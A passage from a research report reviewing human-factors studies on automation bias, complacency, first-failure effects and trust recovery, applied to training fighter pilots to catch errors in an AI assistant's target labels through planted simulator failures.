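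Six students had not opened everything they needed, which is complacency in the ordinary sense. Four others had opened everything but could not correctly say what it showed. The researchers call this "looking-but-not-seeing" and compare it to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something in plain view because their attention is elsewhere. Only one student knew that the data contradicted the aid and still followed the aid, and he could not clearly explain why. Among the 77 students who caught the error, only four could not recall all the necessary readings they had checked.

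The recall errors may not show inattention. Three of the four inattentive students remembered a nitrogen flow as normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it had been far too low. They may have seen the low reading and misremembered it a moment later because they had accepted the diagnosis. The unchanged pace in the earlier experiment makes inattention the better explanation, but that experiment used different students.

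The three AutoCAMS experiments that report this breakdown give very different proportions.

| Experiment | Accepted a wrong diagnosis | Had skipped some of the checks | Had opened all the data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues, 23 students | 17 | about 14 | about 3 |
| Manzey and colleagues, 42 aided students | 18 | 7 | 11 |
| Reichenbach and colleagues, 88 students | 11 | 6 | 5 |

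In total, about 19 of 46 commission errors followed a complete check. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had attributed such errors to people failing to look for other information or discounting it in favour of the computer. Discounting was the least common cause in the only experiment that could distinguish it from inattention.

In a cockpit, looking at data without taking it in may be a greater danger than not looking. AutoCAMS hides its data behind mouse clicks, so a person in a hurry skips them, and the log records this. A fighter's radar picture is always on display. A pilot can glance at it in well under a second and honestly report having checked, so failures to look should be rarer than in the simulation and failures to take in the picture relatively more common. Eye-tracking would show an instructor whether the pilot had looked, but not whether the pilot had taken in the picture.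 The instructor might find that out with the researchers' method, by freezing the simulator just after the pilot accepts a label and asking for the contact's speed, height and heading.

Failure training should probably reward students for reaching the right conclusion rather than for checking the readings, because a student who is praised for opening every reading can learn to open them mechanically. Before acting on the AI's label, a pilot in the simulator could instead have to name the one piece of data that would prove it wrong.

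### Warnings, instruction and experience

Every participant who used the aid in the Berlin experiments was told beforehand that it could make mistakes. The experiments therefore compare a warning alone with a warning plus experience of the aid's failures. They cannot show whether the warning itself helped, because no group used the aid without it.

They do show that a great deal of over-reliance remains after a warning. In the experiment with 56 students, between 36% and 50% of each aided group accepted the aid's one wrong diagnosis, although the researchers had explicitly told them to check, whereas 13 of the 14 students without an aid identified the same fault correctly.

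The students did better with the aid than without it, even though they trusted it too much. In the three blocks when it was available, the aided students got about 100% of the other 18 faults right at the first attempt, and the unaided students about 91%. Counting all 19 faults equally, the aided students solved about 18.6 each on average and the unaided students about 17.3. A student who ignored the aid would have avoided one likely error but made one or two others. These results give measured values for the trade-off between over-reliance and under-reliance that the first section illustrated with invented ones. The comparison could easily reverse if one error were much more serious than the others, as a wrong shot would be.

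The warnings were also bare ones, and none of these experiments tried a briefing that named the aid's weak spot.

Skitka, Mosier and colleagues gave participants fuller instruction, teaching them about automation bias and the errors it causes. This reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Perhaps people find it easier to follow advice to double-check when a recommendation is on the screen. When the automation misses an event, they have to keep searching without a prompt. The Berlin students who experienced misses in practice did keep searching, making about a third more clicks per minute, so experience seems to help with omission errors in a way that explanation does not.

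However, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a well-known 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that simple practice does not overcome complacency. Manzey also helped run the Berlin experiments, and in 2012 he and his colleagues still recommended that training designers consider giving operators practical experience of failures, citing the review in support.

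The two positions are compatible if "prevent" means "eliminate", because no training in these experiments eliminated the errors. Two of the 11 students who had practised with misses still overlooked the first one in the test, two of the 44 who had met an early wrong diagnosis accepted another, and the training did not protect against a different kind of failure. If the verdict means that training makes no useful difference, it conflicts with the fall in omission errors from eight in ten to two in 11, and with the smaller but similar result for commission errors.

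The evidence for the pessimistic view also concerns different training. Practice with an aid that nearly always works reinforces trust in the aid, so there is little reason to expect more such practice to help. Verbal instruction has had mixed results, as shown above. The evidence for training with planted failures is narrower and comes from a few experiments with a few dozen students each, largely from one laboratory and one simulation. It supports the claim that planted failures reduce the kind of error they target for a couple of hours, but it doesn't show whether a pilot who trains in the spring will still be checking labels in the autumn.

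### What students at a slow task can and cannot show

In laboratory tasks like AutoCAMS, researchers can assign people to groups at random, give everyone the same faults in the same order and record every item they check. They can rarely do all of this in cockpits. The finding that protection depends on the kind of failure experienced in training came from experiments with this control. It concerns how people learn about a machine with several functions, and students and pilots may well learn this in similar ways. Manzey and colleagues argue that engineering students resemble the operators who use such systems in industry, and that the simulation is more complex than most laboratory tasks.

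Failure training could affect fighter pilots less or more than it affected the students, who had a few hours' experience of the task and no reputation at stake. Years of instrument flying may have made cross-checking automatic, so that failure training has less to add. Or pilots may trust their own judgement so much that one staged error makes them stop using the aid altogether.

The most obvious difference is time. Faults in AutoCAMS arrived every six or seven minutes. In the experiment with 56 students, those with an aid took 21 to 28 seconds on average, including checks, to settle on a correct repair. The pilot in the opening case of this report has about ten seconds, and a check takes half of that. The Berlin students who checked more thoroughly were no slower to decide, but they were never under enough time pressure for the extra checks to be much of a disadvantage. When there isn't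 time for a full check, a pilot who has learned that an aid can be wrong might check faster, skip the check or reject the recommendation outright. The students in these experiments never had to choose between these responses.

The students could also always check whether the aid was right, because each fault had a distinctive set of symptoms that they could identify if they opened the right readings and understood them. In the air, the pilot's other sensors may be as doubtful as the aid, and an enemy may be trying to deceive both. A pilot who rejects the aid's label because the radar seems to contradict it may be rejecting a correct label, a mistake that was almost impossible in AutoCAMS.

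Probably for this reason, the researchers counted how many students accepted a wrong diagnosis but did not report how many rejected correct ones after meeting a failure. The near-perfect results of the aided students in the experiment with 56 students suggest that people who had only heard a warning seldom rejected good advice. Those students had not yet met an error, however, so their results don't show whether meeting one makes people too suspicious. The equal decision times in the larger experiment are mildly reassuring, since doubtful people usually take longer, but they can't replace a count of rejected correct diagnoses. Of the two rates described in the first section, these experiments measured only over-reliance, using one critical wrong diagnosis per student.

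A wrong repair in AutoCAMS also had minor consequences. The student controlled the cabin by hand for a while and then ordered another repair. People who can correct an error within minutes may reasonably accept more risk than a pilot deciding whether to fire, so the 74% of students who accepted a wrong diagnosis does not predict how many pilots would accept a wrong label. The ranking of training methods is more likely to carry over to pilots than any of the rates, but even that depends on whether pilots keep checking the automation when they have only ten seconds for the whole decision.

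## The first failure and unexpected events in flight simulators

The warned students in the Berlin simulation overlooked the aid's first miss far more often than its second. Researchers use the term "first-failure effect" for people's especially poor response to the first error of an aid that has so far worked well. Failure injection may help partly because pilots then meet that first error in the simulator rather than in the aircraft. Flight-simulator studies allow a partial check of this idea, because researchers have planted unexpected events in them for decades and some have varied how pilots practised beforehand.

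### One first failure per person

Experiments on the effect usually have participants work with an error-free aid until they depend on it, then make the aid fail without warning. In *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, the psychologist Wickens (2021) describes one he helped run at the University of Michigan with a simulated robotic arm. Some participants steered the arm by hand, others steered with a guidance line on the screen, and others supervised an autopilot that followed the line. The guidance was correct throughout several hours of practice and the first six trials. On the seventh, it used wrong coordinates and led the arm into a table, and the proximity warning also failed. Participants with the autopilot performed best when the coordinates were right and worst when they were wrong. The line alone also improved performance while it was correct, and its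 failure did little harm.

An eighth trial with another wrong line would have measured how participants respond once they know that the line can be wrong. Each person can therefore supply only one first failure, which makes the effect hard to study. If training halved the share of pilots who accept the first wrong label, from 40% to 20%, a researcher would need about 80 pilots in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is several squadrons of fighter pilots, and none of them could take part again.

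Some researchers avoid the problem by giving each pilot many failures. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review of failure-detection research, describes a 1968 study in which pilots monitored an autopilot during simulated landing approaches. They missed 39 of 216 failures in which the autopilot stopped controlling the aircraft, but only 5 of 216 in which it made the aircraft drift. Without a caution light, they took almost 16 seconds on average to detect the first kind and about 7 seconds to detect the second. Pilots who meet that many failures probably come to expect them, so they would likely miss more than 18% of failures in which the autopilot stops if each were their first. Even the faster detection time would take up most of the ten seconds the pilot has in this report's opening case.

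### Wrong advice and missing advice

An aid can fail for the first time by giving wrong advice or by giving none. Earlier experiments had compared the two without making sure that both were equally unexpected. Wickens and colleagues solved this in 2015 by testing each kind of failure on a separate group. Both groups ran a simulated industrial process with an aid that worked perfectly for several trials. Then one group lost the aid and the other received a wrong diagnosis from it. A control group worked without any aid throughout.

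Losing the aid made people slower and somewhat less accurate, which the researchers took as a sign of some complacency. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. People who lose the aid know they must do the task themselves, whereas wrong advice makes it seem done. The researchers recommend that an aid show when its confidence is low. For alarms, however, earlier work had found false alarms more troublesome than missed ones, since false alarms teach people to ignore true ones. A fighter assistant that both sounds alerts and recommends shots could therefore lead pilots to rely too little on its alerts and too much on its recommendations.

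Air traffic controllers choosing between manoeuvres face a problem closer to a pilot's. In another experiment that Wickens describes, 48 people with air traffic control experience used an aid that recommended ways to keep aircraft apart. After several blocks of perfect advice, the aid recommended a manoeuvre that solved one conflict but created another. Many more participants failed to keep the aircraft apart at this first failure than when the advice was right. Half of the participants also had a display of the aircraft's altitudes, which they needed to check the advice, and the first failure harmed their performance much less.

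A better display can thus achieve some of what failure training is meant to achieve. In *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, Wickens counts 15 studies of displays or explanations that let people see what automation is doing. Twelve found that these aids reduced the harm from automation failures, and none found that they increased it. A squadron that injects failures into training to make up for a poor display may be using simulator time on a problem that engineers could fix once for everybody. Adding displays has limits in a single-seat cockpit, though, because each one competes for the pilot's visual attention.

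### What happens when automation takes over more of the task

The results from the robotic arm fit Wickens's lumberjack analogy, "the higher the tree, the harder it falls", which holds that the more of a task automation performs, the more it helps while it works and the more harm it does when it fails. Wickens, Manzey and two colleagues examined it in a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The degree rises when automation takes on a later stage of the work, such as choosing an action as well as diagnosing a problem, or when it leaves the operator less control within a stage.

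Few of the original experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each one and calculated rank correlations. A correlation of +1 means performance always improves with more automation, and −1 means it always worsens. The average correlation for routine work was +0.51 over 16 experiments. For taking over manually after the automation failed, the average was −0.34 over nine experiments, five of which showed a decline.

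The trade-off looked much steeper in the experiments that compared automation that only informs the operator with automation that also selects an action, where the averages were +0.68 and −0.90. The −0.90 deserves less weight than its size suggests because it appears to come from only two experiments, both by the Berlin laboratory. If the difference between informing and selecting an action does matter, a label such as the one in Project Overwatch is safer than a recommendation to shoot, and instructors with room for only a few planted errors should use them on recommendations.

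These results apply less to wrong advice than the analogy implies. They describe what happens when automation stops and the operator has to take over. A pilot who loses the link to a CCA is in that position, but a pilot who sees a wrong label on the display gets no signal to take over. Rank correlations also don't show how many more people fail. All but four of the 18 experiments used students, and none trained people with failures, so the meta-analysis offers no evidence on whether such training reduces the drop in performance.

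Researchers also dispute whether the pattern holds among professionals at their real work. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) questioned it after testing it in a realistic setting, and Wickens and others objected that the study had too little statistical power and measurement problems. Skraaning and Jamieson later pointed out that much automation depends on sensors and equipment that can fail while the software works as designed. For example, a damaged antenna can feed a classifier bad data and cause it to mislabel an aircraft. A syllabus that simulates only software errors would omit such cases.

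### How often pilots miss unexpected events

Because each pilot supplies so little data, Hooey, Wickens and colleagues (2009), in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, pooled 26 simulator studies to estimate how often pilots fail to notice unexpected events. They accepted a study only if the event was clear, the correct response was measurable, and nobody had trained the pilots for the event or hinted that it might occur. The events included warning lights, aircraft on the runway, wrong instrument readings and wrong instructions from air traffic control. They weighted each study by its number of pilots.

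Pilots missed 32% of these events, although all were plainly visible. The table separates each pilot's first unexpected event from any later ones.

| Where the event appeared | First event missed | Later events missed |
|---|---|---|
| All locations | 48% | 29% |
| Outside the window | 50% | 23% |
| Inside the cockpit | 41% | 41% |

The overall rate of 32% is close to the rate for later events because about five in six of the pooled observations were evidently later ones. Using 32% to predict a pilot's response to a first surprise would be too optimistic by 16 percentage points.

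Hooey and colleagues attribute the lower rate for later events to forewarning, and they suggest training that reminds pilots what might happen. But they had excluded studies in which anyone cued the pilots. The pilots in the second column differed in having already met an unexpected event, so the comparison is better evidence for failure injection than for reminders. It is still weak evidence, because the first and later events came from different mixtures of studies and were not always alike.

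The bottom row is discouraging for failure injection, because an AI assistant's labels and recommendations appear inside the cockpit, where experiencing one event did not help pilots notice the next. The researchers suggest that pilots see far more of these events in ordinary flying, so even the first one in a simulator was not very surprising. If they are right, pilots who already expected trouble on their instruments still missed two events in five, and training that works by raising expectations would add little. A less discouraging possibility is that the pooled cockpit events differed too much for experience of one to help with another.

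Wrong instructions from controllers are the events that most resemble bad advice from an AI. In some studies, pilots received these instructions by datalink, which shows them as text on a cockpit screen. Pilots missed 69% of the errors sent by text alone, compared with 38% when they also heard the instruction by voice. Some errors were impossible instructions, such as one to climb to an altitude below the current one, and others were inappropriate, such as one to turn onto an occupied taxiway. With text alone, pilots missed 54% of the impossible instructions and 85% of the inappropriate ones. Adding voice reduced the share of inappropriate instructions they missed to 50%. Drawing the route on a map seemed to reduce it only from 86% to 75%, and that difference could be due to chance.

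An AI is more likely to give an inappropriate order than an impossible one, because designers can program software to block an order that contradicts the aircraft's own altitude. A syllabus of crude errors would therefore train pilots to catch the mistakes that software is least likely to make. The high miss rates also suggest that instructors need not disguise errors very cleverly. Most pilots may well miss a plausible but wrong recommendation the first time one appears silently on a screen.

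Pilots missed more unexpected events when they used displays of the kind that fighters already carry. Those using a head-up display, which projects flight data onto a transparent screen in front of the pilot, missed 39% of events, compared with 31% for those without one. Pilots following a path drawn on a cockpit screen missed 45% of events outside the window, compared with 22% for those without the path. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) use the pooled data to test a model of attention in a companion paper, *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*. They trace many accidents partly to unexpected events that are inconspicuous and fall outside the centre of the pilot's vision. A fighter pilot's attention in combat is at least as narrow as an airline pilot's on approach.

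Many of the pooled studies tested people flying alone in small aircraft, without a second pilot who might have caught some of their errors. The rates may therefore apply better to single-seat fighters than to airliners. However, the researchers left out events that pilots could detect only by combining several cues. Comparing a label with the radar picture requires combining cues in this way, so pilots would presumably fail at it more often.

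### Practising the same emergency in different forms

In *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), NASA psychologist Steve Casner and airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams gave 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in-flight emergencies in a high-fidelity simulator. When the emergencies matched what they had practised in training, all 18 pilots handled them flawlessly. The pilots did less well when the same sort of emergency came unexpectedly and in an unpractised form.

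Annemarie Landman, a Dutch researcher who studies how pilots react to surprise, told PsyPost (2018) that skills learned from predictable, scripted scenarios are called "brittle" because they may not hold up in a real emergency. She said it was still unclear how to train pilots for surprise and announced an experiment that would compare predictable with unpredictable practice.

In that experiment, 20 airline pilots flew 14 short runs, about half an hour in all, in a simulated light twin-engined aircraft that was unfamiliar to most of them. Every run contained an engine or rudder failure. Ten pilots knew beforehand which failure was coming and how to respond, and they practised each kind several times in a row before moving on to the next. The other ten knew only that something would fail, and the researchers alternated the kinds of failure and varied the timing, the affected side and the wind.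 Their runs came in pairs, and after the first run of each pair the researchers explained what had failed and what to do about it. This group took longer to identify the failures during practice.

All 20 pilots then took off from a different airport, with a short runway and a crosswind. One engine gradually lost power soon after the start, and the rudder lost most of its effect later in the flight. Nobody had practised landing with both faults. Nine of the ten pilots from the unpredictable group landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten from the predictable group. Of the other eight in the predictable group, four came down elsewhere and four lost control in flight.

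Chance alone would produce a gap this wide about once in 180 experiments, but the size of the gap is much less certain. The results are compatible with a true success rate of 56% to almost 100% for the unpredictable group and 3% to 56% for the predictable group. The throttle settings help to explain the difference. At the speed below which the working engine can overpower the controls, pilots in the predictable group were using 56% throttle on average and those in the unpredictable group 19%, which suggests that the unpredictable group had understood why the aircraft was hard to control.

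The benefit did not clearly extend to a different problem. Before the landing test, every pilot flew a run in which the speed indicator gradually began to read too low. The unpredictable group took an average of 118 seconds to identify the fault and the predictable group took 136, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AutoCAMS students also gained little protection against a kind of failure they had not practised. Varied practice seems to help pilots with new combinations of what they have learned, and to do so much more than scripted practice does.

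The experiment was about handling a damaged aircraft, so the pilots had no advice to accept or reject. A version for fighter pilots would vary the target's speed, the source of the conflicting evidence and the weather while teaching the same lesson, for instance that the classifier makes mistakes when a contact is jamming. The researchers' pairing of runs also looks worth copying. A pilot would first see a wrong label without explanation, be told during the pause what evidence contradicted it, and then face the same weakness in another form.

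### Keeping planted errors unexpected

Wickens recommends exposing people to a failure during training as a form of "inoculation", so that a failure in real use "won't be the first failure". This may not work if trainees know to expect failures. A pilot on a course called "AI failures" will search every recommendation for a mistake and will probably find most of them. Back in the squadron, with no warning of errors, the same pilot may go back to accepting the AI's labels without checking them, and the instructor's records will show only the good results from the course.

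The Dutch experiment gives some reason to think that expecting a failure does less harm than this, because the unpredictable group knew that something would fail on every run and still did much better in the test. They practised working out what had gone wrong. But noticing that something is wrong when everything looks normal is a separate skill, and practice in which every run contains a failure doesn't train it. When a label is wrong, pilots need this skill first, because they have to doubt the label before they can diagnose anything.

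Inside Science reports that pilots in simulator training can often guess what is about to happen from a pattern in the session. For example, suppose each sortie has 20 recommendations and exactly one is wrong. The chance that the first is wrong is 5%. If the first ten are right, the chance for the eleventh is 10%, and if the first 19 are right, the pilot knows that the last must be wrong. Once the error has appeared, the pilot can safely accept everything else. Pilots who discover the rule will check recommendations in a way that makes sense only in that simulator.

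If each recommendation instead has a 5% chance of being wrong, regardless of the others, the pilot can't use earlier recommendations to predict when the next error will come. About 36% of sorties would then contain no error. Training would be uneven, though. Over four sorties, pilots would meet four errors on average, but about one in 12 would meet one or none. Instructors could avoid this by fixing the number of errors for the whole course and scattering them at random among the sorties, without telling pilots the total.

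Sorties without errors are the best place to see whether pilots have started to reject good advice, because any rejection there is a mistake. But they add simulator time. A course that plants eight errors, one per sortie, takes eight sorties, or 16 if half the sorties have no errors. Planting errors in sorties that pilots would fly anyway, to practise tactics or formation flying, would save most of those hours. It would also make the errors harder to predict, since the pilot would be thinking about something else. Instructors would have to watch for side effects, because a pilot who responds to a planted error may abandon the manoeuvre the sortie was meant to teach.

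Varying the kind of error gives pilots less practice with each kind. If instructors spread eight planted errors over missed threats, false labels, bad tactical advice and misinterpreted orders, each pilot meets only two of each. Since protection seems to be specific to the kind of failure practised, two may be too few. Instructors could instead have pilots practise one or two dangerous kinds thoroughly, but the pilots would then be less prepared for the rest.

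Researchers can go further and hide the purpose of a session. In *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight*, van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues (2025) told 20 airline pilots that they were judging the realism of a simulator. The researchers mixed four flights with a gradual engine failure or a build-up of ice with four others, two of which had no problem. Each pilot met both problems twice, once flying by hand and once on autopilot. After the second encounter, only two pilots said they recognised the engine failure from before, and only one said they recognised the icing.

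The disguise therefore worked, perhaps too well for training. The engine failure looked different on autopilot because the autopilot corrected the roll that a pilot flying by hand would have felt. Pilots who do not recognise a problem they met an hour earlier have probably learned little they could use the next time. Missing a cue can be dangerous. When the 20 pilots flew in icing on autopilot, eight noticed the problem only when the aircraft began to stall, although the control column had been moving forward by itself for about a minute and a half. Debriefing pilots after each disguised error would teach them what they had missed, but it would also reveal the disguise. Pilots in a squadron talk to one another, so a cover story would probably last only a few sorties, and pilots who feel tricked may begin to doubt what their instructors tell them about the real system.

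Announcing the practice in general terms seems a better compromise. Pilots would know that any simulator sortie during the year might contain a wrong recommendation, but not which sortie, when or of what kind. The same is true of real flying, so the habit they develop in the simulator would suit the aircraft. The announcement would make them somewhat more suspicious in the simulator than the assistant's true error rate justifies, and the sorties without simulated errors would show by how much.

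### How long the benefit might last

The Dutch pilots took their landing test minutes after practising, and the researchers say the experiment gives no insight into long-term effects. The pooled miss rates compare a pilot's first event with later ones in the same study. After months of correct recommendations, a pilot may find the next wrong one almost as surprising as a first failure. If so, a single course would need regular refreshers.

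Recent research has addressed other questions. The 2025 experiment was about detection in manual and automated flight. *Unraveling the Unexpected* (May 2026) examines which events pilots find most unexpected, how they manage them and what they recommend for training. Experienced pilots' opinions can help instructors choose scenarios, but they can't show how quickly a scenario's effect fades.

An air force could find out at little extra expense by using its routine simulator checks. It could train half of its pilots with planted errors and then, at each pilot's next scheduled check, insert one plausible wrong recommendation into a sortie focused on something else. Because the checks fall at different times after the course, the results would also show how the benefit changes over the months. Each pilot would provide only one data point, but a year or two of checks would provide enough for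 a first-failure study.

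## How trust falls after an error and what restores it

A pilot who catches the AI in a planted mistake may check its next recommendation more carefully or may stop listening to it. Instructors want the extra checking, but a pilot who loses too much trust in the AI turns down good advice. How much failure a course can safely include depends on how far trust falls after an error and what restores it.

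### Recovery through good performance

John Lee and Neville Moray (1992) were among the first to track trust from trial to trial. Their participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant, using automatic or manual control, and rated their trust in the automation. Trust rose while the plant ran reasonably well, fell when a fault occurred and recovered soon afterwards. In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), a dissertation covering four such experiments, Lee found that the effect of a fault spread over several trials, whether the fault was brief or continuous.

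Lee and Moray fitted an equation in which trust on one trial depends on trust on the previous trial, the plant's performance and any fault. In such an equation, a loss of trust shrinks by a roughly constant fraction each trial. Suppose 60% of the loss carries over from one trial to the next (an invented figure). A fault that lowers trust by three points on a ten-point scale would then leave it 1.8 points down after one good trial, 1.1 after two, less than a quarter of a point after five and no measurable amount after a dozen. If a pilot instead kept count of errors, as in the beta model, each error would always have some effect on trust. If trust recovers as in Lee and Moray's equation, the effect of a planted failure could be gone within a sortie.

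Nobody has shown that fighter pilots' trust works this way. In *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, a US Air Force report, Raeth and Reising (1998) adapted the equation to a ground-attack mission with faulty decision aids. They added a term for danger and replaced the single previous trial with a weighted average of several. Moray had told them that earlier trials contributed only noise in the plant data, but they thought combat required including them. Their trust curves are the model's predictions rather than ratings by pilots.

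Operators who lose trust in automation don't always stop using it. In Lee's experiments, use of the automatic controllers depended on both trust and the operators' confidence in their own manual control. Together with individual biases, these accounted for 61% to 87% of the variance in use. An operator who doubts the automation but trusts his or her own control even less may well leave it on. Lee also found that operators monitored automation more often when they didn't trust it, which is the response failure injection aims for. Fighter pilots are presumably quite confident in themselves, so the same drop in trust could lead more of them to ignore the aid. Congratulating them on outperforming the AI might make that worse.

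In *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025), 40 people took three simulated motorway drives of about 15 minutes each in a car that steered itself while they were free to watch videos. On the third drive, the car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds, either early in the drive or late. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 eight times during each drive. Trust fell immediately after the failure and then recovered fully, whether the failure came early or late.

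Earlier researchers disagreed about whether early or late failures harm trust more. Late failures looked worse in questionnaires given after the session, while early ones looked worse when ratings from the whole session were added up. Ebinger and colleagues think the methods produced both results. People who fill in a questionnaire at the end remember the most recent failure best, and a total of ratings includes the whole recovery from an early failure but only part of the recovery from a late one.

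The drivers' monitoring is more worrying for instructors than their trust. The drivers watched the road more as soon as the car began to swerve, and less as soon as the swerving stopped. The Berlin students kept checking even after their trust ratings had recovered. They had been told to check every diagnosis, whereas the drivers had been told nothing about the system's limits and had a video to return to. A pilot in combat always has other tasks to return to, and so may behave more like the drivers.

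Trust can fall temporarily even when automation behaves correctly. Drivers tend to trust a partly automated car less for a while after it recognises that it has reached a limit and asks them to take over. Pilots might likewise trust an AI assistant less after it reports that it cannot classify a contact. Telling drivers in advance why malfunctions happen and how the car will respond can prevent the loss of trust after a malfunction. A similar briefing might keep pilots from overreacting, though it could also remove the surprise that prompts them to start checking the AI.

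Jieun Lee's *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020) repeated the pasteurisation task with students and also tested drivers. It again found that error-free operation restored the trust lost to a fault. But in *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction*, about 40 people who worked with a robot trusted it less after a block without errors and more after a block with failures, which surprised the researchers.

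### Which errors cost the most trust

The same mistake by an aid can reduce trust by different amounts. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people tried to recognise images they had seen earlier. On each of 40 trials they answered alone, received an aid's recommendation, gave a final answer and rated their trust. Their ratings depended partly on how the trial ended (outcome bias) and partly on how the aid compared with their own performance (contrast effect).

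If pilots do the same, how a scenario ends will affect what they learn from it. A wrong label that leads to the loss of a friendly aircraft should reduce trust more than the same label caught in time, although both errors are equally informative about the classifier. Instructors may like a dramatic ending because pilots will remember it, but pilots may also give it too much weight.

High expectations make trust fall further after an error. *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness* reviews evidence that people expect near-perfect performance from automation and so pay too much attention to its errors, which makes trust fall more steeply than it would after a human partner's mistake. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* links the same expectation to a tendency to underestimate the reliability of imperfect aids. Pilots may therefore be more likely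 to abandon a new assistant if their squadron introduces it as nearly infallible.

The type of error also matters, though it affects behaviour more than trust. In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) had 68 people monitor simulated drones with a collision-avoidance aid. The aid was right either every time or 70% of the time, according to Yamani's slides on the experiment (*The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust*, 2025). Some participants had an aid prone to false alarms and others an aid prone to misses. Earlier work had left open whether the two errors affect people differently only because one is easier to notice, so the researchers made them equally noticeable.

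Trust fell by a similar amount whether the aid was prone to misses or to false alarms, and it grew during the experiment only when the aid was perfect. The researchers distinguished acting on the aid's alerts from assuming all was well when it gave none, though both are usually called "reliance". Participants acted on alerts more often when the aid was prone to misses, and they more often assumed all was well without an alert when it was prone to false alarms. Differences in trust helped to explain how participants responded to alerts, but not how they responded when there was no alert.

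This is largely a sensible response. Suppose 50 of 100 drone encounters would end in a collision and the aid is wrong in 30. If all 30 errors are false alarms, the aid gives 80 alerts, of which 50 are right, and is right all 20 times it stays silent. If all 30 are misses, its 20 alerts are all right, but it is right only 50 of the 80 times it stays silent. A well-calibrated operator would therefore trust the first aid's silence and doubt its alerts, but trust the second aid's alerts and doubt its silence. Operators of the two aids might give them the same poor trust rating, and an instructor who saw only that rating would not know which signals each operator had learned to trust.

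This supports the earlier worry that false alarms planted in training teach pilots to ignore true ones. Missed threats should make pilots scan more, which leaves less attention for everything else. Student pilots in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* monitored for traffic conflicts while doing a tracking task that resembled flying. As the alerts became more prone to false alarms, the students complied with fewer of them and did better at the tracking, presumably because they spent less effort on alerts. The researchers still considered extra false alarms justified, because misses had serious consequences. Instructors, unlike designers, can choose which mistakes pilots practise without changing the aid's real threshold.

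Yamani calls error rates of about 30% unrealistically high, so the size of these effects probably wouldn't carry over to a good fighter assistant. But a training course that inflates the failure rate could easily reach that range.

### When trust does not come back

Some people who see an automated aid make errors continue to distrust it more than its reliability warrants. In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (Dzindolet et al., 2003), students looked at pictures of terrain and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present, with help from an automated aid. They considered the aid trustworthy at first. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err.

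Trust can be harder to restore after sustained poor performance at the start than after a single fault. Dalhousie University's *Most people don't trust automation* describes an experiment in which 98 people judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange, a hard task because the split was 51 to 49. An aid recommended an answer on each of 300 trials. Its accuracy fell from 100% to 50% in steps of ten points for one group and rose from 50% to 100% for the other, and trust declined in both. In a follow-up, the aid started at 70% and improved to 100%, and trust rose.

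The Dalhousie researchers suggest that people who had given up on the aid stopped looking at how well it did. Nobody told them when it was right, so they could not learn that it had improved. Over-reliance tends to end when an error becomes obvious, but disuse can last indefinitely, because a pilot who ignores the assistant never sees the correct recommendations that would change his or her mind.

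The experiment was very different from flying a fighter. An aid that is right 50% of the time in a two-way choice is no better than a coin toss, so the early distrust was justified, and the only mistake was keeping it. But a syllabus could create the same conditions if the aid failed in five of a pilot's first ten training trials. Although that failure rate kept the model pilot checking for longest, real pilots might stop consulting the aid. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites work suggesting that an aid may do more harm than good when its accuracy is below 70% to 75%. Keeping planted errors well below a quarter of recommendations seems prudent, though that threshold comes from simpler tasks and would vary with how well pilots perform unaided.

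The Berlin students' trust did recover, perhaps because their one early failure came between an error-free practice session and a run of correct diagnoses. So it may be safer for pilots to see the assistant working well both before and after they see it fail. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, by Lyons, Ho and colleagues, found that test pilots' trust in a system that automatically pulls aircraft away from the ground depended partly on few nuisance activations and partly on training that demonstrated its reliability. That was a case study without a comparison group, but it suggests that training also has to show pilots what an aid does well.

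### Apologies, denials and explanations

Trust repair includes statements made after an error as well as later good performance. In *Maintaining Human-AI Trust*, a thesis on teams of people and AI, Kox (2025) describes a cycle in which trust forms, is violated and then recovers, and in which the machine itself can use repair strategies. De Visser, Pak and Shaw (2018) argued that such strategies would matter more as machines became more autonomous. Researchers usually compare four: an apology, a denial that shifts the blame, an explanation of what went wrong and a promise to do better.

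Attempts to repair trust after a robot's error achieve little on average. Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan pooled 22 experiments, with 3,763 participants in total, that compared a repair strategy with saying nothing. The effect was statistically significant, but Esterwood called it "so small that it's not practically meaningful" (Hindi, 2025, *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*). Apologies and explanations worked best. Instructors probably can't rely on words alone to restore a pilot's trust.

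Repeated errors make trust even harder to repair. In *Three Strikes and You Are Out!* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023), people worked with a robot that made several mistakes and responded to each with one of the four strategies. None of the strategies fully restored how trustworthy the robot seemed. Denials consistently did worst, while apologies, explanations and promises were about equally effective. A course that plants errors throughout a year is closer to this situation than to a single failure. But the pilots know that the failures are deliberate, which may help the instructor.

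*Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025) also found that denial caused more discomfort than an apology or compensation, and that generally trusting people were more receptive to apologies. If that holds for pilots, a reassuring debrief will work best on those already inclined to trust the AI, who need it least.

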